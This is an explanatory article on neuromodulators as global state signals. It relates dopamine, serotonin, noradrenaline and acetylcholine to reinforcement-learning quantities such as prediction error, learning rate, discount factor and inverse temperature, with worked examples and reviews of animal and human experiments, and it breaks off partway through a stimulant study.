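# Neuromodulation as a model for global state signals in artificial learning systems

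## Neuromodulators, learning parameters and the idea of a global state signal

Neuromodulators are chemical messengers in the brain that alter how neurons respond or how the connections between them change, rather than simply exciting or inhibiting the neurons. The main ones released by neurons with long projections through the brain are dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline (norepinephrine) and acetylcholine. Small clusters of neurons make each of these chemicals and release it over a very large area.

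Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have compared the four chemicals with quantities inside learning algorithms, such as the size of each correction or the amount of random exploration. This gives them testable hypotheses about what the chemicals do. For engineers, the comparison suggests a design in which a few widely shared signals adjust how every part of a system learns, while the parts handle the detail.

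### Four small systems with a long reach

Most signalling between neurons happens at synapses, the contact points where one cell releases a transmitter onto another. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) reports that the receptors at a synapse sit tens of nanometres from the release site, the response comes within about a millisecond, and only two cells take part. Neuromodulators mostly work without such contacts. The chemical leaves the axon (the neuron's output fibre), diffuses through the surrounding space and acts on any nearby cell with a matching receptor, a process called volume transmission. In the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions, only about 1% of the swellings along dopamine axons face another cell across a synapse.

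These signals come from small pools of neurons. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* (Avery and Krichmar, 2017) puts their size at thousands of cells in a rodent and tens of thousands in a human.

| Neuromodulator | Where the neurons lie | Where the axons go | Receptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Ventral tegmental area and substantia nigra, in the midbrain | Striatum above all; also prefrontal cortex, amygdala, hippocampus | Five, in two families (D1-like and D2-like) |
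| Serotonin | Raphe nuclei, in the brainstem | Almost all of the forebrain | Fourteen subtypes in seven classes |
| Noradrenaline | Mostly the locus coeruleus, in the brainstem | Nearly the whole brain and spinal cord, sparsely in the striatum | Nine subtypes |
| Acetylcholine | Basal forebrain and two brainstem nuclei; also local cells within the striatum | Widely through the brain | Nicotinic and muscarinic |

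The locus coeruleus supplies noradrenaline to most of the central nervous system from a small number of neurons. Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, counted about 1,500 noradrenaline neurons in the mouse locus coeruleus, in a volume of 0.13 cubic millimetres. This is almost certainly the number on one side of the brain, since the team combined both halves into a single map, and *Monoaminergic Neuromodulation of Sensory Processing* also gives roughly 1,500 per hemisphere for rodents, compared with 15,000 for humans. Su and colleagues traced 132 of the neurons from end to end and found an average axon length of 34 centimetres and a maximum of 70. If the traced cells are typical, the 1,500 neurons on one side have about half a kilometre of axon in total.

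A system of 1,500 neurons can send at most 1,500 separate messages, far fewer than the number of cells that receive them. The real number is probably lower, because neurons in the same system often fire together. Özçete and colleagues note, for example, that shared inputs synchronise the bursts of dopamine neurons. Researchers still disagree about how much the neurons within a system differ from each other, and therefore how much the messages they send to different regions differ.

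A neuromodulator signal that carries little information can still have varied effects, because its effect on a cell depends on the cell's receptors. Most neuromodulator receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly, and the chain makes the cell easier or harder to excite depending on the receptor subtype. D1-like and D2-like dopamine receptors mostly start chains with opposing effects. In the striatum, these two types are largely found on separate populations of neurons, so the same dopamine pulse makes one population easier to excite and the other harder.

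Neuromodulatory activity can be phasic, occurring in brief bursts, or tonic, forming a slowly varying background. According to Özçete and colleagues, dopamine neurons fire tonically at 0.2 to 10 spikes a second, and a burst contains 3 to 10 spikes at more than 10 a second. Serotonin neurons fire more slowly, at 0.03 to 3 a second, with bursts of up to 17. An older account, which Avery and Krichmar review, held that in the striatum D1 receptors respond to phasic dopamine and D2 receptors to tonic dopamine. Özçete and colleagues think this account needs revision. D2 receptors respond within tens of milliseconds to a short, concentrated pulse, and the seemingly steady background of about 2 nanomolar is probably an artefact of probes that average over too much space and time. At close range, even "tonic" dopamine consists of separate, brief pulses. The term is therefore accurate for a firing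 rate averaged over seconds or minutes, but much less reliable for the dopamine that any one receptor encounters.

### Value, prediction error and choice

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Its central idea came from animal psychology. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, an effect known as blocking. Evidently, learning required the outcome to differ from what the animal expected, not just to be paired in time with a cue. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built that principle into temporal difference learning, an algorithm that corrects its predictions from moment to moment.

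The algorithm stores a value V(s) for every state s the agent can be in. The value is an estimate of all the reward to come from that state, with later reward counting for less. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it computes a reward prediction error, written δ, and uses it to correct the old estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = V(s) + αδ

The discount factor γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. The learning rate α, also a constant, is the fraction of each prediction error used to correct the prediction.

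Suppose an agent estimates the value of a state at 0.5. It leaves that state, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state where the best available value is 1. With γ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.4, so the outcome was much better than estimated. The estimate rises to 0.64 if α = 0.1 and to 1.2 if α = 0.5. If the same thing happens on three visits in a row, the agent closes 27% of the gap to the correct value of 1.9 with α = 0.1, and 87.5% with α = 0.5.

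When outcomes are noisy, correcting an estimate quickly makes it less reliable, because a lucky reward moves it as much as an informative one does. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes this as a trade-off between quick learning and stable memory. Its rule of thumb is to set the learning rate α near 1/N to average over about N past experiences. Shrinking α as 1/t, where t is the number of experiences so far, gives a plain average and is the best policy in an environment that never changes, but in a changing environment it makes the agent steadily slower to detect changes.

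The discount factor has a similar rule. If about n steps separate the agent from its goal, γ should be near 1 − 1/n. A reward of 1 that lies ten steps away is worth about 0.001 now at γ = 0.5, 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99. A low γ makes behaviour impulsive. A γ very close to 1 makes values large and hard to learn, and the reward just received is then small compared with the differences between the agent's predictions.

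Values alone do not settle what to do, because an agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate never discovers that the estimate of another option was too low. A common remedy is the softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities. For two options with values Q₁ and Q₂,

P(option 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

Here β is the inverse temperature, which governs how strongly choice favours the option valued highest. Temperature is 1/β, so a higher temperature makes choice more random. If two options are valued at 1 and 0.5, the agent picks the higher-valued one 62% of the time at β = 1 and 92% of the time at β = 5. At β = 0 it picks either with equal probability. Setting β to 5 earns more reward if the value estimates are right. If they are wrong, the agent takes longer to find out, because it tries the lower-valued option only 8% of the time, compared with 38% at β = 1.

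Quantities such as α, β and γ are meta-parameters, also called hyperparameters in machine learning. They govern how a system learns or chooses, whereas weights are the connection strengths that the system learns. Engineers often set meta-parameters by hand.

Experimenters cannot measure these parameters directly in animals, so they estimate them by fitting models to behaviour. Su and colleagues did this with mice that licked one of two water spouts whose reward probabilities changed every few dozen trials. Their model used the softmax rule above, with one learning rate for outcomes that were better than expected and another for outcomes that were worse. In an example session, it predicted 87% of the animal's choices. When researchers report that a drug "raised the learning rate", they nearly always mean a fitted value like these, so the claim depends on the model being roughly right.

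### The dopamine finding of 1997

The main evidence linking these equations to the brain comes from *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), which reported that many dopamine neurons in the macaque midbrain fire in a pattern very close to δ.

The pattern follows from the formula. Suppose a light comes on unpredictably and a reward of 1 follows one step later. Before learning, the light has value 0 and the reward produces δ = 1. After learning, the light has value 1, so the reward produces δ = 1 − 1 = 0. The error now occurs when the light comes on, because the agent moves from a state worth 0 to one worth 1, which gives δ = 0.9. If the light comes on but the reward doesn't arrive, δ is −1. The neurons' firing matched these changes in δ. It rose at unexpected rewards and at cues that predicted reward, stayed at its normal rate at fully expected rewards,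 and fell below that rate when an expected reward was missing. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55 to 80% of the neurons recorded in those experiments behaved this way.

Later work has replicated the core result across tasks, species and recording methods, and has added causal evidence. Steinberg and colleagues used Kamin's blocking procedure in rats and stimulated dopamine neurons with light when the fully predicted reward arrived. The rats then learned about the second cue, as expected if the artificial burst acts as a prediction error.

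Dudhabhate and Costa also describe exceptions. The activity of many dopamine neurons does not resemble a prediction error, especially outside the pathway to the ventral striatum. And a 2013 experiment found that dopamine release in the ventral striatum ramped up as animals approached a reward they fully expected. The basic equation does not predict this ramp, though a modified version can. It is safe to say that a large group of dopamine neurons carries a signal close to δ in tasks that simple temporal difference learning can solve.

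If one chemical represents a term in the learning equations, the others might too. In 2002, the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine each set one of the three meta-parameters.

### What counts as a global state signal

Both the brain's systems and their artificial counterparts fall under a broader notion. A global state signal is a signal with few dimensions that reaches many parts of a learning system and changes how they process or learn, without carrying the detailed content they work on. It has four marks:

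1. Wide reach: the signal arrives at a large share of the system's units or connections.
2. Few dimensions: a handful of numbers describes it, however many units receive it.
3. Slower change than the content it acts on.
4. Action on how processing or learning is done, as opposed to supplying the material for it.

The third mark fits the biology least well. Volume transmission can be quick. Özçete and colleagues report that acetylcholine in the striatum triggers spikes in dopamine axons, with dopamine release following about 10 milliseconds after the stimulus. δ also changes with every outcome, which seems unlike a background state.

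Whether phasic dopamine is slow enough to qualify depends on what one takes the content to be. A pulse that arrives once or twice in a trial of several seconds is slow compared with the spikes that represent a tone or a movement, which come and go in milliseconds, but it is no slower than the sequence of rewards. The signal δ is best treated as a borderline case that meets the other three marks, and a tonic level or a meta-parameter such as α, which may hold steady over many trials, as a clear case.

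The definition excludes rewards, such as the drop of water in the two-spout task. A reward is an event that enters the equation for δ, but it does not determine how the system uses it. In the worked example, a reward of 1 gave an error of 1.4. If the old estimate had been 1.9, the same reward would have given an error of 0 and left the estimate unchanged.

The tone that starts each trial is an ordinary sensory input. It reaches the brain through one sense and is part of the information the brain processes, so without it the mouse lacks a fact about the world. Removing noradrenaline leaves that information available but changes how the brain processes it. A tone can also trigger a burst of noradrenaline, in which case it is a cause of the state signal.

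A task label is harder to separate from a global state signal. For example, one network might sort handwritten digits on some days and photographs of animals on others, with an extra input that identifies the current task. This label is small, may reach every layer, and changes slowly, so it can satisfy the first three marks. But it identifies the task, which the network needs to determine which answers are possible. A signal that recent errors have been larger than usual means the same thing in both tasks and identifies neither. The distinction is less clear when a designer uses the label to switch units on and off, because the label then also changes how the network processes its input.

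### Three places to act

A global state signal can act on weight change, on activity or on choice. In the equations above, α and δ act on weight change by determining how far a stored value moves after an experience. The discount factor also acts on weight change, since it enters through δ and affects behaviour only through what the agent has learned. The biological counterpart is control over plasticity, the capacity of connections to change strength. Su and colleagues list the gating of synaptic plasticity among noradrenaline's known effects.

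A signal that acts on activity changes the current output of units without changing their weights. The simplest such change is in gain, which multiplies all of a neuron's responses by the same factor. At a gain of 0.8, a neuron that fires 10 spikes to one image and 20 to another would fire 8 and 16. Its output is weaker, but it still responds twice as strongly to the second image. *Serotonin Decreases the Gain of Visual Responses in Awake Macaque V1* reports this kind of effect in the primary visual cortex of monkeys.

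β affects choice by changing how decisively the agent uses its stored values, without changing the values themselves or how the agent processes inputs.

Behaviour often does not show which of the three has changed. Suppose a drug makes an animal pick the better spout 62% of the time instead of 92%. Its β may have dropped from 5 to 1. Or β may still be 5, but a lower gain has shrunk the values of the two spouts from 1 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.1. The softmax rule depends only on β times the difference between the values, so both changes give the same choice probabilities, and only recordings from the neurons that carry the values could distinguish them. A lower learning rate can also produce the 62% early in training, before the values have had time to move apart. More trials can distinguish this case, because a slow learner's preference grows with training while a noisy chooser's stays the same.

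## The proposal that each neuromodulator sets one learning parameter

Doya published the full version of his theory in 2002, but his short conference abstract *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999) had already listed all four assignments. He argued there that learning robots mostly worked only in laboratories because the right values for settings such as the learning rate depend on the task, and a human expert had to find them by trial and error. Even primitive animals adapt to unfamiliar places without such help, so he inferred that brains can adjust these settings, or meta-parameters, themselves. He called this capability metalearning and proposed the neuromodulator systems as its mechanism.

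| Neuromodulator | Quantity | What the setting trades off | When a higher value helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error δ | Nothing: it is the error itself | – |
| Serotonin | Discount factor γ | Reach into the future against ease of prediction | Distant goals, predictable surroundings |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature β | Reward from the best-known option against information about the others | Reliable knowledge |
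| Acetylcholine | Learning rate α | Quick learning against stable memory | Little experience, or a recent change in the rules |

### What each setting has to match

An animal whose goal lies ten steps away needs a γ of about 0.9, according to the horizon rule γ = 1 − 1/n. A much higher γ can make a missing reward harder to detect. If every step gives a reward of 1, the value of a state settles near 1/(1 − γ), by the OIST text's reasoning, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. One missing reward is then a tenth of the value at γ = 0.9 but a hundredth at γ = 0.99, where ordinary errors in the estimates can easily hide it.

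The right horizon also depends on how far ahead the learner can predict. Doya (2008), in *Modulators of decision making*, gives the example of surfing, where an expert can plan several moves ahead on a wave that would tip a novice into the water. Deadlines also limit the useful horizon. Most animals must find food before nightfall and before they starve, so looking further ahead is pointless.

The best values of α and β depend on how far the animal can trust what it has learned. In a familiar and reliable place, it should pick the best option it knows nearly every time and hardly revise its estimates. Once it suspects that the rules have changed, it should explore more (a lower β) and learn faster (a higher α). The same event therefore calls for changing both parameters, which is awkward for a theory that assigns them to separate neuromodulators. Either noradrenaline and acetylcholine must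 change together, or one of them sets both parameters.

### The argument and where it can fail

Doya's reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. A learner does well only if its meta-parameters suit its surroundings, so something must keep adjusting them. This is a computational claim.
2. The adjusting signal must reach every site that learns or chooses. This is also computational.
3. The neuromodulator systems reach most of the brain. This is anatomical.
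4. Each chemical has effects that resemble a change in one particular parameter. This is an analogy between biology and the equations.

The parameters clearly need to be adjusted, but it is less clear that this requires a signal that reaches everywhere. A synapse that counted its own updates could shrink its α as 1/t without an outside signal. β matters only where actions compete. γ enters the equations through δ, so a single setting where the brain computes δ might serve the whole system. A broadcast signal is convenient when many regions learn at once and one event makes all their estimates doubtful, but the equations don't require it.

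All four neuromodulator systems project widely, so their reach is little help in working out which chemical sets which parameter. The differences in where they project are a problem for the theory. In Doya's own sketch of the circuit, the striatum predicts reward and the pallidum, the next structure along, selects the action. Noradrenaline axons are sparse in the striatum, so if noradrenaline sets β, it probably has to act through the cortex or some other part of the loop.

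The argument therefore depends mostly on the analogy. Three chemicals can be matched to three parameters in six ways, and the other premises fit all six about equally well. Doya chooses among them by resemblance. Acetylcholine affects plasticity, noradrenaline neurons fire in bursts when an animal is performing accurately, and low serotonin goes with impulsive choice. But noradrenaline also affects plasticity, so it would fit the learning rate, α, almost as well. Avery and Krichmar cite later models that assign the learning rate to noradrenaline or to serotonin.

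Even if every premise is true, it doesn't follow that each chemical sets one parameter, because several chemicals could share control of one parameter, and one chemical could affect several. Doya's 2008 table of experimental and modelling work suggests such overlap. It lists studies of serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline under the discounting of delayed rewards, and studies of noradrenaline and serotonin under switching and exploration. It lists no neuromodulator under learning rate, only studies of the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region that helps to evaluate costs and rewards. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024) build on the mapping in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* but call it potentially overly simplistic.

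A theory of shared control would fit such findings better, but it would also fit almost any drug result. The strict mapping is more useful to experimenters because an experiment could show that it is wrong.

It can also be hard to tell when the proposal has failed. In the 1999 equations, δ, the dopamine signal, is multiplied by α when the agent learns and by β when it chooses. A drug that halved δ would therefore have the same effect on behaviour as one that left δ alone and halved both α and β.

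### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

Angela Yu and Peter Dayan asked what each chemical measures, whereas Doya had asked what it controls. *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of a familiar cue, and that noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, which arises when observations differ so much from expectations that the situation itself has probably changed. The terms come from an earlier paper, *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty* (Dayan and Yu, 2002), which concedes that "expected uncertainty" sounds like a contradiction.

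Their example is a weather forecast. Suppose someone checks it every morning and knows it is wrong about one day in ten. A single wet day after a dry forecast is no reason to stop relying on it. But if the forecast is wrong on five days out of seven, perhaps because El Niño has set in, this person should suspect that the old record no longer applies and start looking at the clouds instead.

Yu and Dayan designed a task to make the idea precise. On each trial, several coloured arrows point left or right at random, and then a light comes on at one side. One colour predicts the side of the light with a fixed reliability, and the other colours are irrelevant. Occasionally, the experimenter changes the relevant colour and its reliability without warning. When the arrow the subject relies on points the wrong way, the subject has to decide whether the prediction failed by chance or the relevant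 colour has changed.

The ideal solution keeps a probability for every combination of colour and reliability, which Yu and Dayan considered too costly for a brain. Their cheaper version assumes one relevant colour at a time. The level of acetylcholine (ACh) stands for the estimated chance that this arrow misleads, and the level of noradrenaline (NA) for the doubt that it is the relevant arrow at all. The learner should conclude that the situation has changed when

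NA > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

The less reliable the arrow is, the more evidence it takes to abandon it. If the arrow is wrong on 1% of trials, a doubt of about 2% is enough. The threshold rises to 23% if the arrow is wrong on 15% of trials, and to 37.5% if it is wrong on 30%.

The two chemicals therefore have opposite effects on the decision to switch. They work together in predicting where the light will appear, since reliance on the arrow is proportional to (1 − ACh)(1 − NA), and either kind of uncertainty reduces it. Yu and Dayan also simulated losses of each chemical over 600 trials with two changes of colour. Halving noradrenaline made the learner notice the first change late and miss the second. Halving acetylcholine made it often mistake ordinary misses for changes. Halving both did less damage than halving either alone.

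This last result is the hardest to reconcile with the proposal that each neuromodulator sets one parameter. If the model is right, the effect of removing noradrenaline depends on how much acetylcholine is present, so neither chemical's level alone determines a parameter.

The quantity closest to α in the model is a count of the trials since the current colour became relevant, which Yu and Dayan place in the prefrontal cortex rather than assign to a neuromodulator. The count determines how far a single outcome shifts the estimate of the cue's reliability. Noradrenaline affects the count indirectly, because a detected change restarts it and so gives the next few outcomes more weight.

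They also acknowledge that their acetylcholine signal mixes ignorance, which shrinks with experience, with noise in the task, which doesn't. This is a serious problem for setting a learning rate, because α should be high when ignorance is high and low when noise is high. If acetylcholine rose in both cases, it could not set α correctly without another signal to distinguish them.

The theories of Doya and of Yu and Dayan can still be combined, because Doya's concerns the output of a neuromodulator system and Yu and Dayan's concerns its input. In Lee and colleagues' combined account, the agent measures an uncertainty, and the corresponding neuromodulator tracks it and sets a learning parameter. Combining the theories reveals a disagreement about noradrenaline.

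### Noradrenaline: focus or exploration?

In Doya's mapping, more noradrenaline means a higher β and more consistent choice of the best option. In the combination that Lee and colleagues use, more noradrenaline instead means more uncertainty about the situation, and therefore a lower β and more exploration. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the firing pattern, because Doya argued from phasic bursts while they argue from the tonic level.

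*An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function* (Aston-Jones and Cohen, 2005) presents an influential theory that distinguishes two modes of firing in the locus coeruleus. Both had been recorded in monkeys performing simple detection and decision tasks. In the phasic mode, the neurons have a moderate baseline firing rate and fire a burst once the animal has in effect decided what it saw, and its responses are accurate. In the tonic mode, the baseline rate is high, the bursts disappear, and the animal is easily distracted.

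Aston-Jones and Cohen explain both modes by a change in gain, and call the account adaptive gain theory. In their description, a unit's output depends on its input as

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−gain × input))

This has the same form as the softmax rule for two options, with gain in place of β and the input in place of the difference between the values. Raising the gain of a unit that compares two values is therefore the same as raising β, which makes noradrenaline a natural candidate for setting Doya's parameter.

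The effect of a rise in gain depends on its timing. Suppose a unit triggers a response when its output passes 0.8. At a gain of 1, a target that supplies an input of 2 gives an output of 0.88, which triggers the response, and a distractor that supplies 0.5 gives only 0.62. At a gain of 4, the distractor also gives 0.88, so if the gain stays at 4, the animal responds to both. If the gain instead jumps to 4 just after the target has won the comparison, the target dominates the input and the extra gain speeds the response. Aston-Jones and Cohen compare the burst to a filter in time, and report that this timing raised the rate of reward by roughly 10 to 20% in a two-layer model.

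The tonic mode worsens performance in the current task, but Aston-Jones and Cohen argue that it is useful when the task is no longer rewarding. A persistently high gain makes the animal responsive to things outside the task, some of which may lead to something better. In their theory, the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex, which evaluate rewards and drawbacks, control the switch between modes. While an animal is still learning, it gets little reward and the tonic mode favours exploration. As dopamine strengthens the rewarded actions, the animal gets more reward and the phasic mode takes over. If the source of reward runs out, the tonic mode returns.

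Engineers often get a similar effect by annealing, or starting with a high temperature and lowering it as the agent learns. The usual schedule is fixed in advance, so it can't respond when a source of reward disappears. Adaptive gain theory offers a way for the temperature to adjust itself, which is what Doya wanted from a theory of metalearning.

Behaviour looks more random in the tonic mode, but β need not have fallen in the literal sense. In the softmax rule, a higher gain on the values can only make choice less random. The apparent randomness arises because the gain applies to everything, including inputs unrelated to the options' values. An experimenter who fitted the softmax rule to such an animal would report a lower β even though the gain had risen.

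Aston-Jones and Cohen also describe an inverted-U relation between tonic activity and performance. Performance is poor when tonic activity is very low and the animal is drowsy, best when it is moderate and accompanied by strong bursts, and poor again when it is high. A drug that raises tonic noradrenaline should therefore make choices more consistent in a drowsy animal but more random in an alert one. To get a definite prediction from the proposal that noradrenaline sets β, one must specify the firing pattern and the starting level.

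Sebastien Bouret and Susan Sara proposed another account, the network reset theory, in 2005. In Lee and colleagues' summary, noradrenaline reorganises activity across the cortex when the rules of the environment shift, so that behaviour can adapt. Yu and Dayan hold a related view of the phasic burst, which they liken to an interrupt signal. In adaptive gain theory, the burst instead helps to carry out a decision within the current task. Adaptive gain theory therefore predicts a burst for a routine target in a well-practised task, while a reset theory predicts one only if every target counts as an interruption.

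A reset is an event rather than a parameter, but it can look like a change in the learning rate, α. For example, an animal might value the left spout at 0.9 when that spout stops giving rewards. With α = 0.1, the estimate takes six unrewarded trials to fall below 0.5. A reset to 0.5 would produce about the same drop in one trial, and it would appear in a fitted model as a brief jump in α to about 0.44. A finding that noradrenaline raises α could therefore be evidence for a reset.

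### Tonic dopamine and the cost of time

Dopamine's link to δ is the best supported of the four, but it mainly describes bursts of dopamine activity. Dopamine neurons also respond to striking or novel events regardless of their reward value, as Avery and Krichmar note, and dopamine has long been known to affect vigour, meaning how fast and how hard an animal works. Yael Niv and colleagues proposed an explanation in which the tonic level has its own function.

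Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, set out the reasoning for a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat chooses how long to take over each press, a time τ. Hurrying costs effort, and the cost is c/τ, where c is a constant, so halving the time doubles the cost. Dawdling is costly as well, because the rat could have spent the time earning. If it earns ρ per second on average, a press that takes τ seconds costs ρτ in lost reward. The sum of the two costs is smallest at

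τ* = √(c/ρ)

With c = 4, the best time is 2 seconds when ρ = 1 and 1 second when ρ = 4. In practice ρ depends on how fast the rat works, so ρ and the best time have to be solved for together. Niv and colleagues proposed that tonic dopamine, especially in the ventral striatum, represents ρ. A rise in tonic dopamine would then signal to the whole system that each second spent means more lost reward, and the animal should speed up.

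If this is right, dopamine signals δ in its bursts and, on a slower timescale, ρ in its background level. Doya's list doesn't include ρ, which also overlaps with the role he gave serotonin, setting the discount factor. Niv and colleagues' model has no discount factor, and it penalizes delay only because each second of delay forgoes an average reward of ρ.

Suppose an animal can have a reward of 3 after four seconds or a reward of 1 after one second. When ρ = 0.5, subtracting ρ for each second of waiting leaves 3 − 2 = 1 for the larger reward and 0.5 for the smaller, so the animal should wait. When ρ = 1, the larger is worth −1 and the smaller 0, so it should take the quick one. Doya's 2008 review also argues that such a choice seems impulsive but can be the better policy, because it frees the animal to move on. A researcher who fitted a discount factor to these choices would find that γ had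 dropped and might look for a change in serotonin, even though the change was in dopamine.

The two explanations make different predictions if the animal can use the waiting time. Doya compares standing in line for a restaurant table with leaving one's name and going shopping. An animal that can collect other rewards during the delay loses little by waiting, so a high ρ no longer favours the quick reward, but a low γ still does.

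## Tests of the proposal in animals and people

A decisive test of Doya's mapping would change one neuromodulator, estimate all the learning parameters from behaviour, and check whether only the predicted parameter changed. Few experiments come close to this, because many drugs act on two or more neuromodulators at once, and many studies report a score, such as the share of impulsive choices, instead of fitted parameters.

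### Serotonin and the discount factor

The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid it can get only from food. Experimenters can therefore try to lower a volunteer's serotonin for a few hours with a drink that contains other amino acids but no tryptophan. In *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards*, twelve people drank a mixture on each of three days, with no tryptophan, a standard amount or an excess. Six hours later, the tryptophan in their blood had fallen or risen as intended.

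Schweighofer, Bertin and colleagues (2008), in *Low-Serotonin Levels Increase Delayed Reward Discounting in Humans*, used this method with healthy volunteers who chose between small rewards and larger, delayed ones. The volunteers had to keep updating their estimates of the rewards. With low serotonin, they took the small reward more often, and the fitted model had a lower γ (steeper discounting) than in the normal and high conditions. The speed of learning (set by α) and the variability of choice (set by β) did not change significantly. This pattern is almost exactly what the strict mapping predicts.

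The weak point of these tests is the manipulation, tryptophan depletion. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of reviews, notes unresolved doubts about whether it reliably lowers serotonin in the brain. Depletion may also have side effects, such as changes in the brain's blood vessels, that could alter behaviour on their own.

Researchers can avoid this problem with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an optical fibre can switch them on or off. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) reviews one such experiment, in which animals chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Silencing serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe, the forebrain's main source of serotonin, at the moment of decision made the animals more impulsive. Activating the neurons made them less impulsive.

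Results from waiting tasks fit the theory less well. In *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin*, Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018) measured how long mice waited for food on trials when none came. Activating the serotonin neurons made the mice wait longer if food came on 75% of trials, but not if it came on 50% or 25%. The effect was also larger when the timing of the food was unpredictable. A higher γ would raise the value of delayed food by the same factor whatever its probability, so it doesn't obviously explain by itself why the effect depended on probability.

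Doya and colleagues concede that simple reinforcement learning with discounted rewards has trouble explaining these results. They propose that serotonin makes the mouse overestimate the chance that food is coming. Suppose a mouse has waited without food past the time by which 80% of deliveries arrive. If it began with a 75% expectation of food, it should now put the chance at 38%, but if it began at 95%, it should still put the chance at 79%, so it has good reason to stay. Raising the initial expectation from 25% to 45% lifts the current estimate only from 6% to 14%. The overestimate therefore matters most when food is likely. The effect also depends on uncertain timing, because if food always came at a known moment, a mouse that had waited past that moment would know that none was coming.

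In both kinds of task the mouse has to hold still, so serotonin might simply suppress action, as an older theory held. Lottem, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Activation of serotonin neurons promotes active persistence in a probabilistic foraging task*, designed a task to rule this out. Mice shuttled between water ports at opposite ends of a box. Each nose poke into a port could yield a drop of water, but the chance fell with every poke until the mouse was better off crossing to the other port, where the chance was high again. On a random half of the trials, light activated the serotonin neurons from the first poke until the mouse left.

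In ten mice with light-sensitive serotonin neurons, stimulating those neurons raised the average from 13.61 to 14.73 pokes per visit, an increase of about 8%. Six control mice without the light-sensitive neurons showed no increase. Stimulation did not lengthen the journey between ports, even when the researchers applied it during the journey, and it did not affect the next visit. Lottem and colleagues conclude that serotonin promotes persistence, including in active work, rather than passivity.

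A higher γ should make a well-adapted forager leave a port earlier, but the stimulated mice left later, so this result is not further evidence for γ. The richer port is the delayed reward, and an animal that discounts steeply stays to collect what is available now. For example, if the chance of a drop starts at 0.8 and shrinks by 15% with each poke, and travel takes as long as three pokes, the number of pokes that earns the most discounted reward is 9 at γ = 0.7, 6 at γ = 0.9 and 5 at γ = 0.99. A mouse that compared the next drop only with giving up altogether would behave differently, but these mice seem to have taken the other port into account. They left when their reward rate had fallen to 0.20 drops per second, close to their overall average of 0.19.

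### Why volatility should raise the learning rate

Volatility is how often the rules linking actions to outcomes change. It differs from noise, which makes outcomes vary even while the rules stay fixed. Both produce surprises, but they require opposite changes in α.

Suppose an option is rewarded 75% of the time, and then the rate suddenly drops to 25%. A learner whose estimate stands at 0.75 needs, on average, seven trials to bring it below 0.5 if its learning rate α is 0.1, but only two if α is 0.4. The slow learner is therefore wrong most of the time if the odds reverse every ten trials, but loses little if they reverse every sixty. While the odds stay at 75%, however, chance wins and losses typically push the fast learner's estimate off by about 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the slow learner. Because 0.75 is only 0.25 above the halfway point, the fast learner will often abandon a good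 option even though its odds haven't changed.

Animals seem to adjust their learning rate, α, when the odds change. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* reports that, across 2,630 blocks of trials, rats' fitted learning rates were higher in the first ten trials after a change than in the last ten before the next one. A theory of metalearning should therefore predict how a neuromodulator affects this adjustment, not just whether a drug raises α. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* (Cook, Swart and colleagues, 2019) reports that several earlier studies found faster learning after drugs that boost the catecholamines, the chemical family that includes dopamine and noradrenaline. But some of those studies used tasks that were volatile throughout, where a high α is always right, so they couldn't distinguish a higher α from a better-adjusted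 one.

Cook and colleagues therefore mixed the two conditions. Their 102 volunteers chose repeatedly between a blue and a green box. In stable phases, the odds held for 50 to 60 trials, and in volatile phases they reversed every 10 to 30. Each volunteer did the task once on a placebo and once on 20 milligrams of methylphenidate, which blocks the transporters that clear the catecholamines. The gap between the volunteers' learning rates in volatile and stable phases was wider on methylphenidate than on the placebo.

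As a simpler measure, Cook and colleagues estimated how closely each person followed the rule "repeat a win, switch after a loss", which is how someone with α = 1 would behave. The weight of this rule rose from 0.34 in stable phases to 0.41 in volatile ones on the placebo, and from 0.29 to 0.42 on the drug. Most of the change came from the stable phases, where people on the drug seemed to react less to misleading losses, although the difference between drug and placebo in those phases alone fell just short of statistical significance. The drug had no detectable effect on how people learned the reliability of a second source of information, a frame that "advised" one of the boxes. People chose correctly 69% of the time on both the drug and the placebo.

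Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2025), in *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, found a similar pattern with another stimulant. After a drug-free first session, they gave 94 healthy adults 20 milligrams of methamphetamine on one day and a placebo on another. Participants decided whether to gamble on symbols whose odds changed every 30 to 35 trials. Some symbols paid off 20% or 80% of the time, while others were less predictable, paying off 30% or 70% of the time.

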